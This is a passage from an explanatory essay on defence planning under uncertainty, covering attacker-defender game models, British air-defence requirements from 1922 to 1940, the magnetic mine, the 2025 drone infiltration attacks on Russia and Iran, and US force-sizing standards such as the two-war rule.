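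A report that the enemy may be stronger than expected can be a reason to buy less defence. This follows from weighing cost against damage when the damage has a ceiling, though a worst-case planner would rarely consider it. Someone like McNamara, who wanted Assured Destruction whatever the cost, would not be persuaded.

A stronger attacker may also strike several sites. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* finds that a defender who wrongly assumes the attacker will strike only one target suffers higher expected losses. An attacker with a larger budget spreads its resources over more targets. A defender with a small budget should put a larger share of it into the most valuable target than a defender with a large budget.

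Attackers can also differ in their attitude to risk. In *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, Qian, Haskell and Tambe note that most models assume an attacker who maximises the average reward, although studies have found that terrorist groups and some other attackers avoid risk. In the example with a budget of 0.5, the average reward is the same at both sites, but an attack succeeds 56 per cent of the time at the first and 94 per cent at the second. A cautious attacker would choose the second. A defender who knew the attacker was cautious could move some protection there and lose less.

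### Mistaking one kind of attacker for another

Researchers call an attacker *strategic* if it takes the defences into account when choosing a target. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, asked what happens when a government is wrong about whether an attacker is strategic. They used the $675 million that the federal government gave 47 American urban areas in 2004 and estimates of each area's expected property losses from terrorism, which ranged from $413 million in New York to $0.2 million in Fresno.

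In one version, each $1 million spent on an area lowers an attack's chance of success by about 1 per cent of its current value. Against a strategic attacker, the government should defend only six areas and make the expected loss the same in each. The non-strategic attacker in this version strikes New York or Chicago with equal probability, so a government that expects this attacker should defend only those two. The table shows the expected loss under each plan.

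| Government's plan | Strategic attacker | Non-strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| For a strategic attacker | $20.9 million | $20.9 million |
| For a non-strategic attacker | $57 million | $7.5 million |

If the government wrongly expects a non-strategic attacker, a strategic one attacks undefended San Francisco, and the mistake costs $36 million. Wrongly expecting a strategic attacker costs $13 million. The plan for a strategic attacker is therefore better unless the probability of a non-strategic one exceeds 0.73. Shan and Zhuang found that this threshold was never below 0.58 across a wide range of budgets and assumptions, though they acknowledge it can fall below 0.5 in extreme cases.

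The same reasoning explains the threshold of 0.625 in the two-site example. With a budget of 0.3, wrongly expecting the attacker with a grudge adds 3 to the defender's loss, while wrongly expecting the calculating one adds 1.8. Planning for a strategic attacker is a sensible starting point, but good evidence that the attacker has a fixed target can justify a different plan.

Shan and Zhuang say their results support the complaint that governments neglect the most valuable targets. New York received $47 million of the 2004 money, while the plan for a strategic attacker would have given it $298 million. But this result depends heavily on how effective the spending is, which Shan and Zhuang assume rather than measure. If each $1 million instead cut an attack's chance of success by 63 per cent, the highest effectiveness they consider, the government should defend all 47 areas. Their formula would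 then give New York about $19 million and Fresno about $12 million, a more even division than the one Congress was criticised for.

### What better information is worth

A planner who could find out which kind of attacker it faced would avoid both mistakes. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and *q* is 0.5, so the planner protects the first site. If a spy reports that the attacker is strategic, the planner changes nothing, but if the spy reports a grudge against the second site, the planner moves the budget there and saves 1.8. The expected value of the report is therefore 0.9.

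Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information*, find the same pattern in a model where even a non-strategic attacker adjusts its effort to the defences at its chosen target. Learning the attacker's type has no value if the defender already believed the truth strongly enough to act on it. It also has little value to a defender who can afford to protect everything, and is usually most valuable at intermediate budgets.

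In most of their numerical examples, learning whether the attacker is strategic is worth more than learning which target a non-strategic attacker prefers, because the best defence against a strategic attacker spreads protection over several sites, while the best defence against a non-strategic one concentrates it on the likely targets. The order can reverse when the attacker is probably non-strategic and prefers the less valuable site. Defenders can sometimes learn about target preferences from specialists. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) uses experts' partial rankings to estimate how much terrorists care about different features of a target, so the experts need not supply exact numbers.

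Without such information, a planner can choose an allocation that does tolerably well against either attacker. In the two-site example with a budget of 0.3, the regret rule puts 0.1875 at the first site and 0.1125 at the second. Whichever attacker appears, the expected loss is 1.125 more than with the best allocation for that attacker. If the planner had correctly guessed that the attacker was strategic, the expected loss is 8.125 instead of 7, or 16 per cent more, but the largest possible regret falls from 1.8 to 1.125.

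*Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information* (Nikoofal and Zhuang, 2012) applies a related method when the defender knows only a range, with no probabilities, for how much the attacker values each target. Specialists call what the planner gives up by using such methods the "price of robustness". According to Hausken, the defender in this model protects every target, unlike the defender in Bier and colleagues' model. So whether a small site deserves any protection can depend on how the planner treats uncertainty, even if everyone agrees on the site's value.

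### Evidence from real security planning

The models assume that attackers respond to defences, and some evidence supports this. Zhuang and Bier quote the 9/11 Commission's conclusion that terrorists analyse defences and plan accordingly. Economists who studied records of past attacks also found that as governments protected official and military targets better, terrorists turned more to businesses and private individuals.

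Nikoofal and Gümüs argue that the 2001 attackers may have ignored defences, because New York and Boston were among the areas that received the most homeland security money between 2000 and 2008. The evidence is weak because most of that period came after the attacks, and the money may have been a response to them.

There is much less evidence that the models improve security. Shan and Zhuang's study uses real budgets and loss estimates, but it calculates what would happen under assumed behaviour and does not compare its predictions with actual attacks. Hausken leaves validation to later research. Zhuang and Bier wrote that they did not expect planners to use their model for specific decisions, because its inputs are so hard to estimate.

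A field test of defences would be difficult. Attacks are rare, and if nobody attacks a protected site, the defences may have deterred an attacker or there may never have been one. Even a successful attack doesn't necessarily mean the defences failed. Bier suggests that occasional small attacks might show that a defence is working, if they replace larger ones.

Planners have adopted randomisation more readily than the full models. Shan and Zhuang cite computer systems, developed by 2010, that plan random patrols for airline security. They also report that in 2013 many of the US Department of Homeland Security's methods for analysing risk and dividing its budget did not model how an attacker would respond.

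## How an attacker's range and bases change the requirement

In the models of terrorist attack, the attacker can reach every target and the defender has to guess which one it will choose. An air force can reach only targets within range of its bases. If it gains range or moves closer, the defender may need far more protection, even though the attacker has no more weapons than before.

Suppose fighters at one base can cover 200 km of coast, 100 km in each direction, between the first warning of a raid and its arrival. A coast of 600 km then needs three bases. Now suppose the attacker captures nearby airfields, which halves the warning time and lets raids reach 1,200 km of coast. Each base now covers only 100 km, so the defender needs 12 bases. Either change alone would have doubled the number of bases to six, but the effects multiply, so together they quadruple it.

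The real increase could be larger, because fighters spend part of the warning time getting off the ground. If take-off and climb take five minutes, a 20-minute warning leaves 15 minutes of flight, enough to cover 100 km at 400 km/h. A ten-minute warning leaves only five minutes, enough for 33 km in either direction, so each base covers 67 km and the defender needs 18 bases. If a new detection system restored the 20-minute warning along the whole 1,200 km, six bases would be enough.

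British planners faced this problem in the summer of 1940, when Germany captured airfields from Norway to Brittany. By then they had been working on the country's air defences for 18 years. The official history, *The Defense of the United Kingdom* (Collier, 1957), records what they asked for, what they got and which enemy they had in mind.

### France as a measuring standard

In 1919 the British government adopted the *ten-year rule*, an assumption that the Empire would not fight a major war for ten years. It was meant to help departments revise their budgets after the First World War ended suddenly, but governments kept renewing it until 1932, and each renewal restarted the ten years. Collier argues in his first chapter, *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, that the rule was worse than useless for long-term planning because it assumed the answer to the question planners are supposed to ask. The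 Committee of Imperial Defence, in which ministers and service chiefs discussed strategy, reaffirmed the rule in June 1931. Within a year Japan had attacked Shanghai, and Britain could not protect its interests there without risking a war it was not ready to fight.

The government enlarged the air force despite the rule. In the early 1920s France had a striking force of about 300 bombers and 300 fighters, while Britain's nearest equivalent had fewer than 40 aircraft. Ministers thought war with France almost inconceivable, but they needed a standard for the size of the force, and France was the strongest air power within reach of Britain. In August 1922 they approved 23 squadrons. In June 1923 they replaced this with a scheme for 52 squadrons, containing 394 bombers and 204 fighters, which roughly matched the French total.

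Bombers outnumbered fighters because the Air Staff, the air force's senior planners, believed that bombing the enemy was the best defence. Hugh Trenchard, their chief, at first wanted only 13 fighter squadrons. According to Alexander's *Despised and Neglected*, four senior commanders proposed between 14 and 20, and Trenchard settled on 17.

As in the coverage calculation, time and distance determined where the fighters were positioned. Observers could not reliably detect bombers before they reached the coast, and fighters then had to climb to 14,000 feet, so the planners began the main fighting zone 35 miles inland. A bomber flying at 100 miles an hour covers that distance in 21 minutes, and one flying at 200 takes half as long. By the early 1930s bombers flew about twice as fast as in 1918, so controllers needed to send up fighters while the enemy was still out at sea. Engineers built huge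 concrete acoustic mirrors to pick up the sound of distant engines, but the results were disappointing.

Governments also postponed the scheme's completion, first to 1936 and then to 1938. By the spring of 1932 the air force had 42 of the 52 squadrons, but the army was much further behind with the guns and searchlights. In 1928 it could have manned the lights in only two of the ten fighter sectors. Collier criticises governments most sharply for using the improbability of a French attack to postpone measures that would have been useful against an attack from any direction, until catching up became prohibitively expensive.

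### Turning the defences towards Germany

In February 1934 a committee of officials and service chiefs named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy". Collier explains in *Disarmament and Rearmament* that they had plenty of evidence that Germany was rearming, but none that it meant to attack Britain.

Edward Ellington, the head of the air force, thought the 17 fighter squadrons already planned were enough to defend against Germany, a more distant enemy than France. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he pointed out that a line protecting London from the direction of Germany was shorter than the one facing France. His argument was reasonable if the line had to protect only London and the country as far north as the Wash, on the east coast. But German bombers crossing the North Sea could also attack the industrial towns of the Midlands and the north. In 1935 another committee recommended a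 continuous zone from the river Tees, in north-east England, round London to the Solent, on the south coast.

| | Plan against France, as modified | Plan against Germany, 1935 | "Ideal" plan, 1937 | Plan of 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter squadrons | 17 | 25 | 45 | 53 |
| Heavy anti-aircraft guns | 218 | 456 | 1,264 | 2,232 |
| Searchlights | 624 | 2,160 | 4,700 | 4,128 |

The first two columns leave out most ports, so they understate the earlier requirements for guns and lights. Geography explains only part of the growth. The German air force was also expanding, and in 1937 the minister responsible asked the planners, for the first time, to ignore what industry could supply. Their earlier figures had partly reflected what they thought the Treasury would pay for.

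The change of enemy from France to Germany also reduced the value of Britain's bombers. French aircraft factories were close together near Paris, which made them convenient targets. Under the expansion scheme of 1935, 30 of the 70 bomber squadrons were to have light bombers that could not reach worthwhile targets in Germany without bases on the Continent. The government had hoped that a larger bomber force would deter Germany, but nearly half of that force could not have carried out the threat from Britain.

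Radar did more than any increase in numbers to make the defences workable. In February 1935 the physicist Robert Watson-Watt and his colleagues showed that an aircraft reflected radio waves strongly enough for a receiver to detect it up to eight miles away. By July they could detect one at 25 miles or more. In 1937 planners expected the finished stations to detect aircraft above 3,000 feet at up to 40 miles along the most threatened coasts, and later equipment did better. Fighters could now wait on the ground instead of flying constant, exhausting patrols, and they could still meet raids at the coast or even over the sea.

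The 1923 requirement of 52 squadrons covered bombers and fighters together. In September 1939 Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, told the Air Ministry that by the Air Staff's own estimate the country needed 52 *fighter* squadrons. The number of fighter squadrons required had thus tripled, although the total was the same. In a despatch published in The London Gazette (1946), Dowding put his strength at the time at the equivalent of 34 squadrons. The chapter *The Eve of the War* divides the 52 into 46 squadrons for the main defences, four for coastal shipping and two for the naval base at Scapa Flow, in Orkney. The Air Staff had calculated the 46 in 1938 from Germany's probable striking power and the chances of interception.

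Dowding asked for 12 new squadrons. The ministry first offered two, then agreed to eight, and in October ordered ten more. By the end of 1939 he had 51 squadrons at home, though about a third were not fully trained. He had almost reached the approved number when the assumptions behind it failed.

### What the fall of France changed

All the plans against Germany relied on German fighters being unable to reach England from German airfields. Dowding therefore expected bombers to arrive without an escort, and had good hopes of defeating them with very small losses. The air force had even ordered the Defiant, a fighter suited to such a battle, with a four-gun turret for attacking bomber formations. Over the Netherlands in May 1940, Defiants did well against unescorted bombers but suffered heavily when they met fighters in strength. Two Defiant squadrons still counted towards Dowding's total in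 July, although escorts had made them of limited use by day.

The defences also had open flanks. In January 1940 the continuous system ended at the Firth of Forth in Scotland and at Tangmere in Sussex, with little beyond except outposts at Bristol and Scapa Flow. Dowding pointed this out in two letters in early February and asked for more airfields, communications and means of tracking raids. The ministry told him it had approved the proposals on 8 May, two days before Germany attacked France and the Low Countries.

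Air Commodore Donald Stevenson, the Air Ministry's director of home operations, gave another warning in March. He recommended 27 more fighter squadrons, seven of them immediately. According to *The Opening Phase*, the ministry worried about aircraft production and was reluctant to delay the growth of its bomber force. It approved three squadrons, also on 8 May, and scheduled a discussion of four more for what turned out to be the day of the German attack.

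After France fell, Stevenson calculated that security would require 120 fighter squadrons. Dowding had 58 on 9 July, some of them still forming or re-equipping. Stevenson knew that 120 was out of the question, so he asked for 20 more squadrons than Dowding had. As Collier recounts in *The Battle of Britain*, the factories might have equipped them, but the air force did not have the pilots. Instead it gave four extra aircraft to each of 36 existing squadrons, for resting pilots to fly in an emergency.

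The calculated requirement had risen from 52 to 120 in less than a year, although the number of German bombers had hardly changed. Germany had 1,180 long-range bombers when the war began, and about 1,260 in the air fleets facing Britain in July 1940. Collier gives Stevenson's total but not the calculation behind it. Some of the rise may have come from exaggerated forecasts, since early in 1940 the Air Staff expected Germany to have well over 2,000 bombers by the autumn. But the new bases had also greatly enlarged the area to defend. From Brittany, bombers could cross or skirt the thinly defended south-west to reach Wales, the Mersey and Northern Ireland. The western ports were also becoming more important, because the navy was moving ocean convoys to them, partly in response to the threat from the same bases.

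The defence needed more airfields, guns, and radar and observer coverage as well as more squadrons. A new fighter group in the south-west began work in July with four squadrons for three sectors, too few good airfields, and gaps in its radar and observer coverage. A group planned for the north-west was not ready for operations until December. When France fell, the army had 1,204 heavy anti-aircraft guns against a target of 2,232, which had been set before Germany had the new bases. Commanders took guns from London and other towns to protect aircraft factories and airfields.

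### Paying to keep the attacker at a distance

A government can spend on denying an enemy nearer bases as well as on defending against attacks from those bases. The British officials who named Germany as the main danger in 1934 also wanted a force that could reach the Continent within a month of war breaking out. It would help to secure the Low Countries, where British fighters and observation posts could make London easier to defend. Ministers cut the army's share of the proposed spending by about half and relied more on air power.

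Alexander sees the failure to support France as the flaw in this strategy, because Britain would not have had to fight the Battle of Britain if France had held out. He argues that a stronger British army and air contingent would have reduced the risk of French defeat. That is plausible, but it is hard to know how much they would have reduced it. The French army was far larger than any force Britain could have sent by 1940.

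The same choice arose over fighters in May 1940. Dowding opposed sending more squadrons to France, and calculated that he had already lost the equivalent of 16. In his introduction to *Battle of Britain Despatch*, a reprint of Dowding's account, the historian Sebastian Cox disputes the popular view that Dowding alone saw clearly. If more fighters could have stopped the German breakthrough, sending them would have been the best way to defend Britain, because it would have kept German aircraft out of French bases. The decision therefore depended on whether the battle in France was already lost. The home requirement of 52 squadrons could not settle that, because planners had calculated it assuming that French bases would stay in friendly hands.

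The air force lost 386 Hurricanes and 67 Spitfires, its two modern fighters, in the campaign. If France could not be saved, each extra squadron sent there made Britain harder to defend just as the requirement more than doubled.

### British estimates and the true figures

British planners overestimated the number of German bombers, but by much less than the Americans later overestimated Soviet missiles. The table's figures for May 1940 come from *The Stocktaking*, Collier's chapter on the review the service chiefs carried out as France was collapsing.

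| | British estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers, 1939 | 1,650 | 1,180 |
| Reserve aircraft, September 1939 | About five times too high | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Bombers and dive-bombers, May 1940 | About 3,000 | About 2,000 |
| Fighters, May 1940 | At least 1,400 | About 1,800 |

The British overestimated bomber strength by 40 to 50 per cent, which gave them some unintended margin. That margin was small compared with the 2.3-fold increase in the number of squadrons required. The British did not overestimate fighter strength, and fighters mattered much more once they could escort the bombers.

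British planners made larger mistakes about how Germany would use its air force. They feared a "knock-out blow" from the air at the start of the war, with up to 700 tons of bombs a day in the first fortnight. There is no evidence that Germany had even provisional plans for one. Its air force trained mainly to support armies, which made it less dangerous to London in 1939 than the British believed. But that training also helped the German army conquer the countries from which the air force attacked Britain a year later.

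The Germans counted more accurately. They credited Dowding with 50 squadrons of single-engined fighters, and he had 48 ready and four more forming or re-equipping. They expected about 675 of the aircraft to be serviceable on a given day, and he could count on sending up about 600. Yet their formal survey of the British defences did not mention radar. They knew the stations existed but thought little of them, so they underestimated how effectively Dowding's fighters could fight.

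### What carried over and what did not

Radar, central control and the observer network kept most of their value when the German bases moved. Radar stations between the Wash and the Solent could detect raids from France as well as Germany. By 1940 controllers could combine reports from radar and observers and direct squadrons towards a raid anywhere the network reached. Volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked aircraft after they crossed the coast. Their posts needed little equipment, so the air force could extend the network into the south-west fairly quickly.

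The old system was valuable partly because it had been planned against France. Planners in the 1920s had arranged London's defences to meet attacks from the south and south-east, where German aircraft came from in 1940. Alexander notes that the fighting zone of the 52-squadron scheme extended west to Bristol. The zone proposed against Germany in 1935 stopped at the Solent. Turning the defences towards Germany, the likelier enemy, therefore moved effort away from a region that soon needed it, though the army had never had enough searchlights to equip the older zone properly.

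The existing stations were badly placed for the new threat. Fighters near London could do little to protect Liverpool or Belfast, and the sparsely populated areas that now needed bases often lacked both airfields and telephone lines. The air force had prepared for part of the change. It had considered a south-western group before the war and began building a headquarters near Bath in February 1940, three months before the attack on France.

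A shortage mattered less if Britain could make it up quickly. From June to October 1940, factories delivered 2,354 fighters, against the 1,722 expected. Balloon production had roughly tripled since the first months of the war, and planners expected it to grow further. They did not expect similar growth for anti-aircraft guns. At the end of July, the country still had only about half the heavy guns and less than a third of the light guns that planners had wanted before the German advance.

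The shortage of trained pilots was the hardest to fix in advance, because a reserve of fighter pilots, unlike a store of spare aircraft, loses its value unless it is continually renewed. Dowding had 1,253 pilots in July, against an authorised 1,450, and Collier doubts that foresight alone could have prevented the shortfall. A peacetime air force would have had to recruit more young men than it could employ, keep them in practice, and replace them as they grew too old. It would also have had to persuade a government to pay for this before war looked likely.

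### How far planning explains the outcome

Alexander attributes the British victory in 1940 largely to the continuous development of air defence since 1922, and Jordan reaches a similar conclusion. They have good evidence for continuity. Fighters intercepted 83 per cent of daylight raids on London in exercises in 1931, four years before the first radar experiment. The organisation Dowding inherited already knew how to use early warning by the time radar could provide it.

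Planning explains the timing less well. When Britain and Germany came close to war over Czechoslovakia in September 1938, Fighter Command could mobilise 29 squadrons, but only five had modern fighters, and their guns did not yet work above 15,000 feet. Radar gave partial cover from the Wash to Dungeness, in Kent, and the army had about a third of the guns that planners had proposed. A year later the defences were much stronger, and Germany then made no heavy air attack on Britain for most of another year. The defenders made good use of this extra time, which was not a result of their planning.

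German mistakes also helped Britain. Cox thinks that systematic attacks on the radar stations would have seriously weakened the defences, but Germany did not persist with the attacks it made in August. In one week that month, the Germans claimed to have destroyed 4.5 times as many British aircraft as they actually had. Such errors led them to believe in early September that Fighter Command was near exhaustion, and encouraged them to turn their attacks on London.

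Fighter Command also won with about half of the 120 squadrons Stevenson had thought necessary. His figure may have been too high, or he may have been trying to meet a more demanding standard. He wanted security for the country, while Dowding needed to preserve his force so that Germany could not win control of the air and invade. The main daylight attacks also fell on the south-east, where the defences were strongest. Heavier attacks on the west might have exposed the shortage.

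The defences failed at night, as in November 1940, when German bombers passed over Coventry for hours without a single successful interception. The small group of experts who set radar priorities had put long-range warning ahead of equipment for night fighting. Collier thinks they were right, because Britain would probably have lost the daylight battle otherwise. But the daylight victory is not evidence that 58 squadrons were enough to protect British cities.

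### The magnetic mine

At sea, both the attacker's capability and its access surprised the defenders. In 1918 the Royal Navy had used magnetic mines, which lie on the seabed and explode when they detect the magnetic field of a steel ship. Between the wars the Admiralty often considered that another country might use them, but it had too little money to prepare for every danger. When war began, every available minesweeper was equipped only for mines that explode on contact.

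German submarines and surface ships laid mines in British coastal waters from the first week of the war, although the Admiralty had not seriously considered that surface ships might. In September and October mines sank 59,027 tons of shipping. In November seaplanes began dropping mines by parachute. A naval patrol could try to intercept a ship, but a seaplane did not have to cross the coast and could often escape detection by flying just above the water.

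The navy recovered partly through luck. On the third night of mine-dropping, watchers near Southend saw an object fall into tidal water, and the falling tide uncovered it. Lieutenant-Commander J. G. D. Ouvry and his helpers removed the detonator with non-magnetic tools made locally for the job. Once experts knew how the mine worked, they reduced the magnetic fields of ships and used pairs of minesweepers to tow electric cables that exploded the mines at a safe distance. The navy swept 74 magnetic mines in the first six months of the war and 213 in the next three.

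Some months before the war, the Admiralty had planned a magnetic sweep and a special ship for destroying mines, but it shelved both for lack of funds. The experts later revived these plans in a new form. Equipping the whole fleet against every kind of mine would have been expensive, but building and testing one working sweep would have cost much less and might have saved weeks.

### Drones launched from inside the country

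Distance protects a target only if the attacker's weapons have to fly that distance. In June 2025, Ukraine and Israel each launched drones from inside the country it was attacking, so defences against distant aircraft and missiles gave little warning.

On 1 June Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones. The drones had a short range, so its agents smuggled them into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers parked within range of the bases. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten, including long-range bombers that Russia no longer makes.

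On 13 June, Israel attacked Iran from both inside and outside the country. Its agents had smuggled in drones and other weapons, which they used against air defences and missile launchers as Israeli aircraft began a much larger attack. Planners who had treated infiltration and air attack as separate problems would have missed how infiltration made the air attack easier.

The coverage calculation shows why more bases of the same kind would not have helped. If fighters need five minutes to take off and climb, and a drone arrives three minutes after somebody first sees it, each base covers no distance. The defender has to stop the drones before launch or protect each target directly, with guards, jamming, nets or shelters.

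Russia and Iran responded partly by searching for weapons already inside their borders. Russian police stopped and inspected lorries, and Iran arrested hundreds of people it accused of spying. Russia also moved some bombers to more remote airfields, including one in the far north-east. Drones flying from Ukraine have to travel farther to reach those airfields, but a lorry can still approach any base that has a road.

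In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 6 June 2025 to tighten controls on drones near sensitive sites, and in August the Pentagon created a joint task force to speed up the development and purchase of defences against small drones. Such defences usually protect only the site where they stand, so the number a country needs depends more on how many sites it wants to protect than on how far away its enemies are.

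## Choosing a standard for force size when no single enemy is certain

British planners between the wars knew which air force they were measuring their own against, even when they did not expect to fight it, as with France. A government with allies on several continents, however, may have many possible enemies, none of them certain, so it has to decide which of them its forces must be able to beat and how many at the same time.

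A *force-sizing standard* is a rule for deciding how large a force should be. To apply one, officials pick scenarios, decide how many the forces must handle at once, settle how much risk to accept, and then count the units needed.

In *U.S. Military Capabilities and Forces for a Dangerous World*, a RAND study, Ochmanek, Wilson and colleagues (2017) apply these steps to five possible opponents of the United States: China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and jihadist groups. They estimate that defeating a North Korean invasion of the South would take 16 American army brigades, 24 Air Force fighter squadrons, five aircraft carriers and 30 amphibious ships. If the government wants to be able to win one major war at a time, and accepts the risk that a second enemy will attack during that war, the Korean scenario determines the size of the army. A war with Russia would need only nine brigades, and wars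 with China or Iran three each.

The army needs more than sixteen brigades because part of it is always busy elsewhere. In peacetime, five other brigades are in Europe or working against jihadists, and units that have just come home from a long deployment are not ready for another. Allowances like these raise the requirement to 27 brigades. The planners repeat the count for each type of unit, using whichever scenario needs the most. For fighter squadrons, that is the Russia scenario, which requires 28 squadrons for the war and 48 in total.

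| | Planned for 2019 | One major war | One major and one regional war | Two major wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army brigades | 30 | 27 | 30 | 31 |
| Air Force fighter squadrons | 51 | 48 | 64 | 69 |
| Aircraft carriers | 11 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Cost a year | $591 billion | $583 billion | $610 billion | $628 billion |

The number of wars planned for affects the size of the air force much more than the size of the army. Planning for two major wars instead of one adds 21 fighter squadrons but only four brigades.

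### Named enemies or general abilities

*Threat-based planning* starts from named enemies. The planner imagines how a war with each might begin and works out the forces needed to win it. Troxell (1997), in *Force Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, says the method appeals because it answers a plain question: whether the country can beat a particular opponent. That clarity helps when planners have to persuade a legislature to pay for the forces.

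*Capabilities-based planning* starts from what any enemy might do, such as invade a neighbour at short notice or mine a strait. The planner then works out what the defender's forces must be able to do in response, and these abilities are the "capabilities" in the name. The method suits a period when nobody knows who the enemy will be. But planners find it hard to explain why a list of abilities requires ten divisions rather than eight.

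During the Cold War, the United States set its standards for force size against named enemies. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted enough conventional forces for "two and a half wars": a Soviet attack on Western Europe, a Chinese attack in Asia and a smaller conflict elsewhere. By 1970 President Nixon had cut this to one and a half, partly because the Soviet Union and China had fallen out and partly to match the forces the United States had, which had never been enough for two and a half wars.

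### The two-war standard

The collapse of Soviet power left American planners without an enemy large enough to justify their forces. In April 1991 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he was running out of demons and was down to Castro and Kim Il Sung. His plan for a smaller military, the Base Force, started from the likely budget and the capabilities it could buy. Les Aspin, then a congressman, objected that planners could not choose capabilities without reference to a threat, and proposed using Iraq's strength as the measure of a regional enemy. Meanwhile, Powell's staff were moving towards requiring a force that could fight two regional wars.

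Aspin became Secretary of Defense in 1993, and his Bottom-Up Review made it an official requirement that American forces be able to win two major regional wars that began at nearly the same time. The review's scenarios were an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and a North Korean invasion of South Korea, starting about 45 days apart.

According to Troxell, the Pentagon thought one such war would need five army divisions, four or five aircraft carriers with their escorts, up to 100 bombers, and one or two Marine expeditionary forces, each with about a division of troops and its own aircraft. Paul Davis and Richard Kugler, in a chapter of the RAND collection *Strategy and Defense Planning for the 21st Century* (Khalilzad and Ochmanek, 1997), put the Air Force's share at ten fighter wings. Doubling these figures gives ten army divisions and 20 fighter wings, which is what the United States kept. It gives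 only eight to ten carriers, but the navy had 12. Peacetime duty helps explain the difference, because the navy needs about 3.5 carriers to keep one on station abroad, given the time lost to travel, repairs and overhauls.

Supporters of the standard mainly argued that it strengthens deterrence. A government that can fight only one war may hesitate to fight it, for fear of having no forces left for another, and if it does fight, another enemy may take advantage. In 1994 the United States both reinforced South Korea during a crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme and sent forces to Kuwait to deter Iraq. Troxell cites 22 nearly simultaneous crises between 1946 and 1991 that required American forces, though most crises are much smaller than the wars the standard assumes.

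Critics pointed out that the United States had not had to fight two such wars at once even during the Cold War. Troxell answers that American strength had prevented them. He may be right, but the record would look the same if no second enemy had ever meant to attack. His argument also complicates the expected-cost rule, under which a planner buys more only if a large threat is likely enough. If a second war is unlikely because of the extra forces, its low probability is a poor reason to give them up. Davis and Kugler call this mistake the "likelihood fallacy".

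A cheaper alternative was "win-hold-win", in which the United States would halt the second invasion, finish the first war, and then counter-attack the second invader. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Troxell quotes, considered this ordinary economy of force. Davis and Kugler objected that the second invader would have time to dig in, while the ally's army might be worn out before American help arrived. An enemy who foresaw this might also doubt that the Americans would return to dislodge him. The objection is strongest where the ally is weak or the defender must give up a lot of ground.

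### What two fixed scenarios can hide

In another chapter of the RAND collection, Davis, Kugler and David Gompert argue that the Pentagon had begun to tailor forces to the details of its two scenarios, down to getting units to the region just in time to win. A fixed scenario specifies the warning, the allies and the available bases, so planners cannot see how much the result depends on these assumptions.

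Analysts examined some 100,000 outcomes of a simulated war with Iraq over Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. In one group of these, Iraq threatened Saudi ports and airfields from the start and had mined the Strait of Hormuz. Unless the United States began deploying about a week before the war, its forces first had to secure the ports and clear the mines. This gave the Iraqi army nearly another week to advance, and the results were bad.

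In the 1990s planners assumed that Iraq and North Korea had larger forces than seemed likely, but assuming a stronger enemy did not solve the problem. Davis points out in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* that a scenario that is harder in one respect is often easier in another. For example, an enemy that assembles a very large army also gives warning. A plan that seemed to prepare for the worst case could therefore depend on optimistic assumptions about time and bases.

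Even the number two was imprecise. Davis and Kugler judged that American forces could fight more than two regional wars in easy conditions, but might struggle with one if warning was short, allies were weak or bases were closed to them. Peacekeeping and other small operations, which neither scenario covered, were also exhausting some units. The standard was politically fragile too, because if North Korea had collapsed, many people would have called for cutting the forces that its threat had justified, including forces the United States wanted for other reasons.

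Troxell replied that nobody can plan forces without scenarios, because planners have to judge a force against some task. He also argued that good planners had always combined the two methods. In the 1950s, for instance, the US Army prepared mainly for war with the Soviet Union but also wanted to be able to send three divisions to any overseas theatre within two months. Troxell was willing to vary the warning, the enemy's strength and its strategy, as long as two wars remained the basic measure. He thought Korea and the Gulf were the most dangerous cases in the near term. The government could turn down a peacekeeping mission, he argued, but it could not safely leave a vital interest undefended.

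The two sides were closer than their labels suggest. Davis also starts from threats, and objects only to relying on one or two fixed versions of them. He and Kugler thought the two-war standard was sensible and wanted to add two tests: whether American forces could keep Europe, the Gulf and East Asia stable in peacetime, and whether they could fight one difficult war without neglecting the other two regions.

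All three tests gave nearly the same answer of nine or ten army divisions, 20 fighter wings, and 11 to 13 carriers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Davis and Kugler admit that their estimates are soft and rely on current forces and rules of thumb. Their peacetime calculation for the army and air force starts with the units already stationed abroad and adds the units needed to relieve them, so it will tend to recommend something like the present force.

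### Varying the warning, the enemy and the access

In his monograph, which he finished soon after the attacks of September 2001, Davis sets out a fuller method:

1. List the conflicts that might plausibly happen, including unlikely ones.
2. For each, vary the circumstances: the warning, the allies, both sides' aims and strategies, the size and quality of the forces, the terrain and weather, and the assumptions built into the model.
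3. Pick out the few missions that are both important and difficult, and choose a measure of success for each.
4. Test different packages of forces to find the circumstances in which each succeeds or fails.
5. Choose among the packages within a budget.

One of his missions is to stop an invading army within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait, using only aircraft and missiles. He varies the enemy's strength through the army's speed, 35 or 70 km a day, and the number of armoured vehicles the defender must destroy before the army halts, 1,000 or 3,000. The second number depends on morale as well as size, since a poorly motivated army stops sooner. Warning affects how many aircraft are in place when the war begins, which he sets at 100 or 200. Access here means the defender's access to the battlefield, which American forces must reach before they can fight. An enemy can reduce the number of aircraft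 by frightening neighbouring states into refusing bases, and its air defences can keep the remaining aircraft away from its army for one or five days.

Davis found that the goal could be met only if several conditions all held. The army had to be slow and to halt after losing 1,000 vehicles. The defender had to overcome or avoid the attacker's air defences within a day, and to have at least 100 aircraft, each destroying at least four vehicles a day. If the air defences hold for five days, even the slower army covers 175 km before anyone attacks it. An army moving at 70 km a day has only 30 km left after one day's delay.

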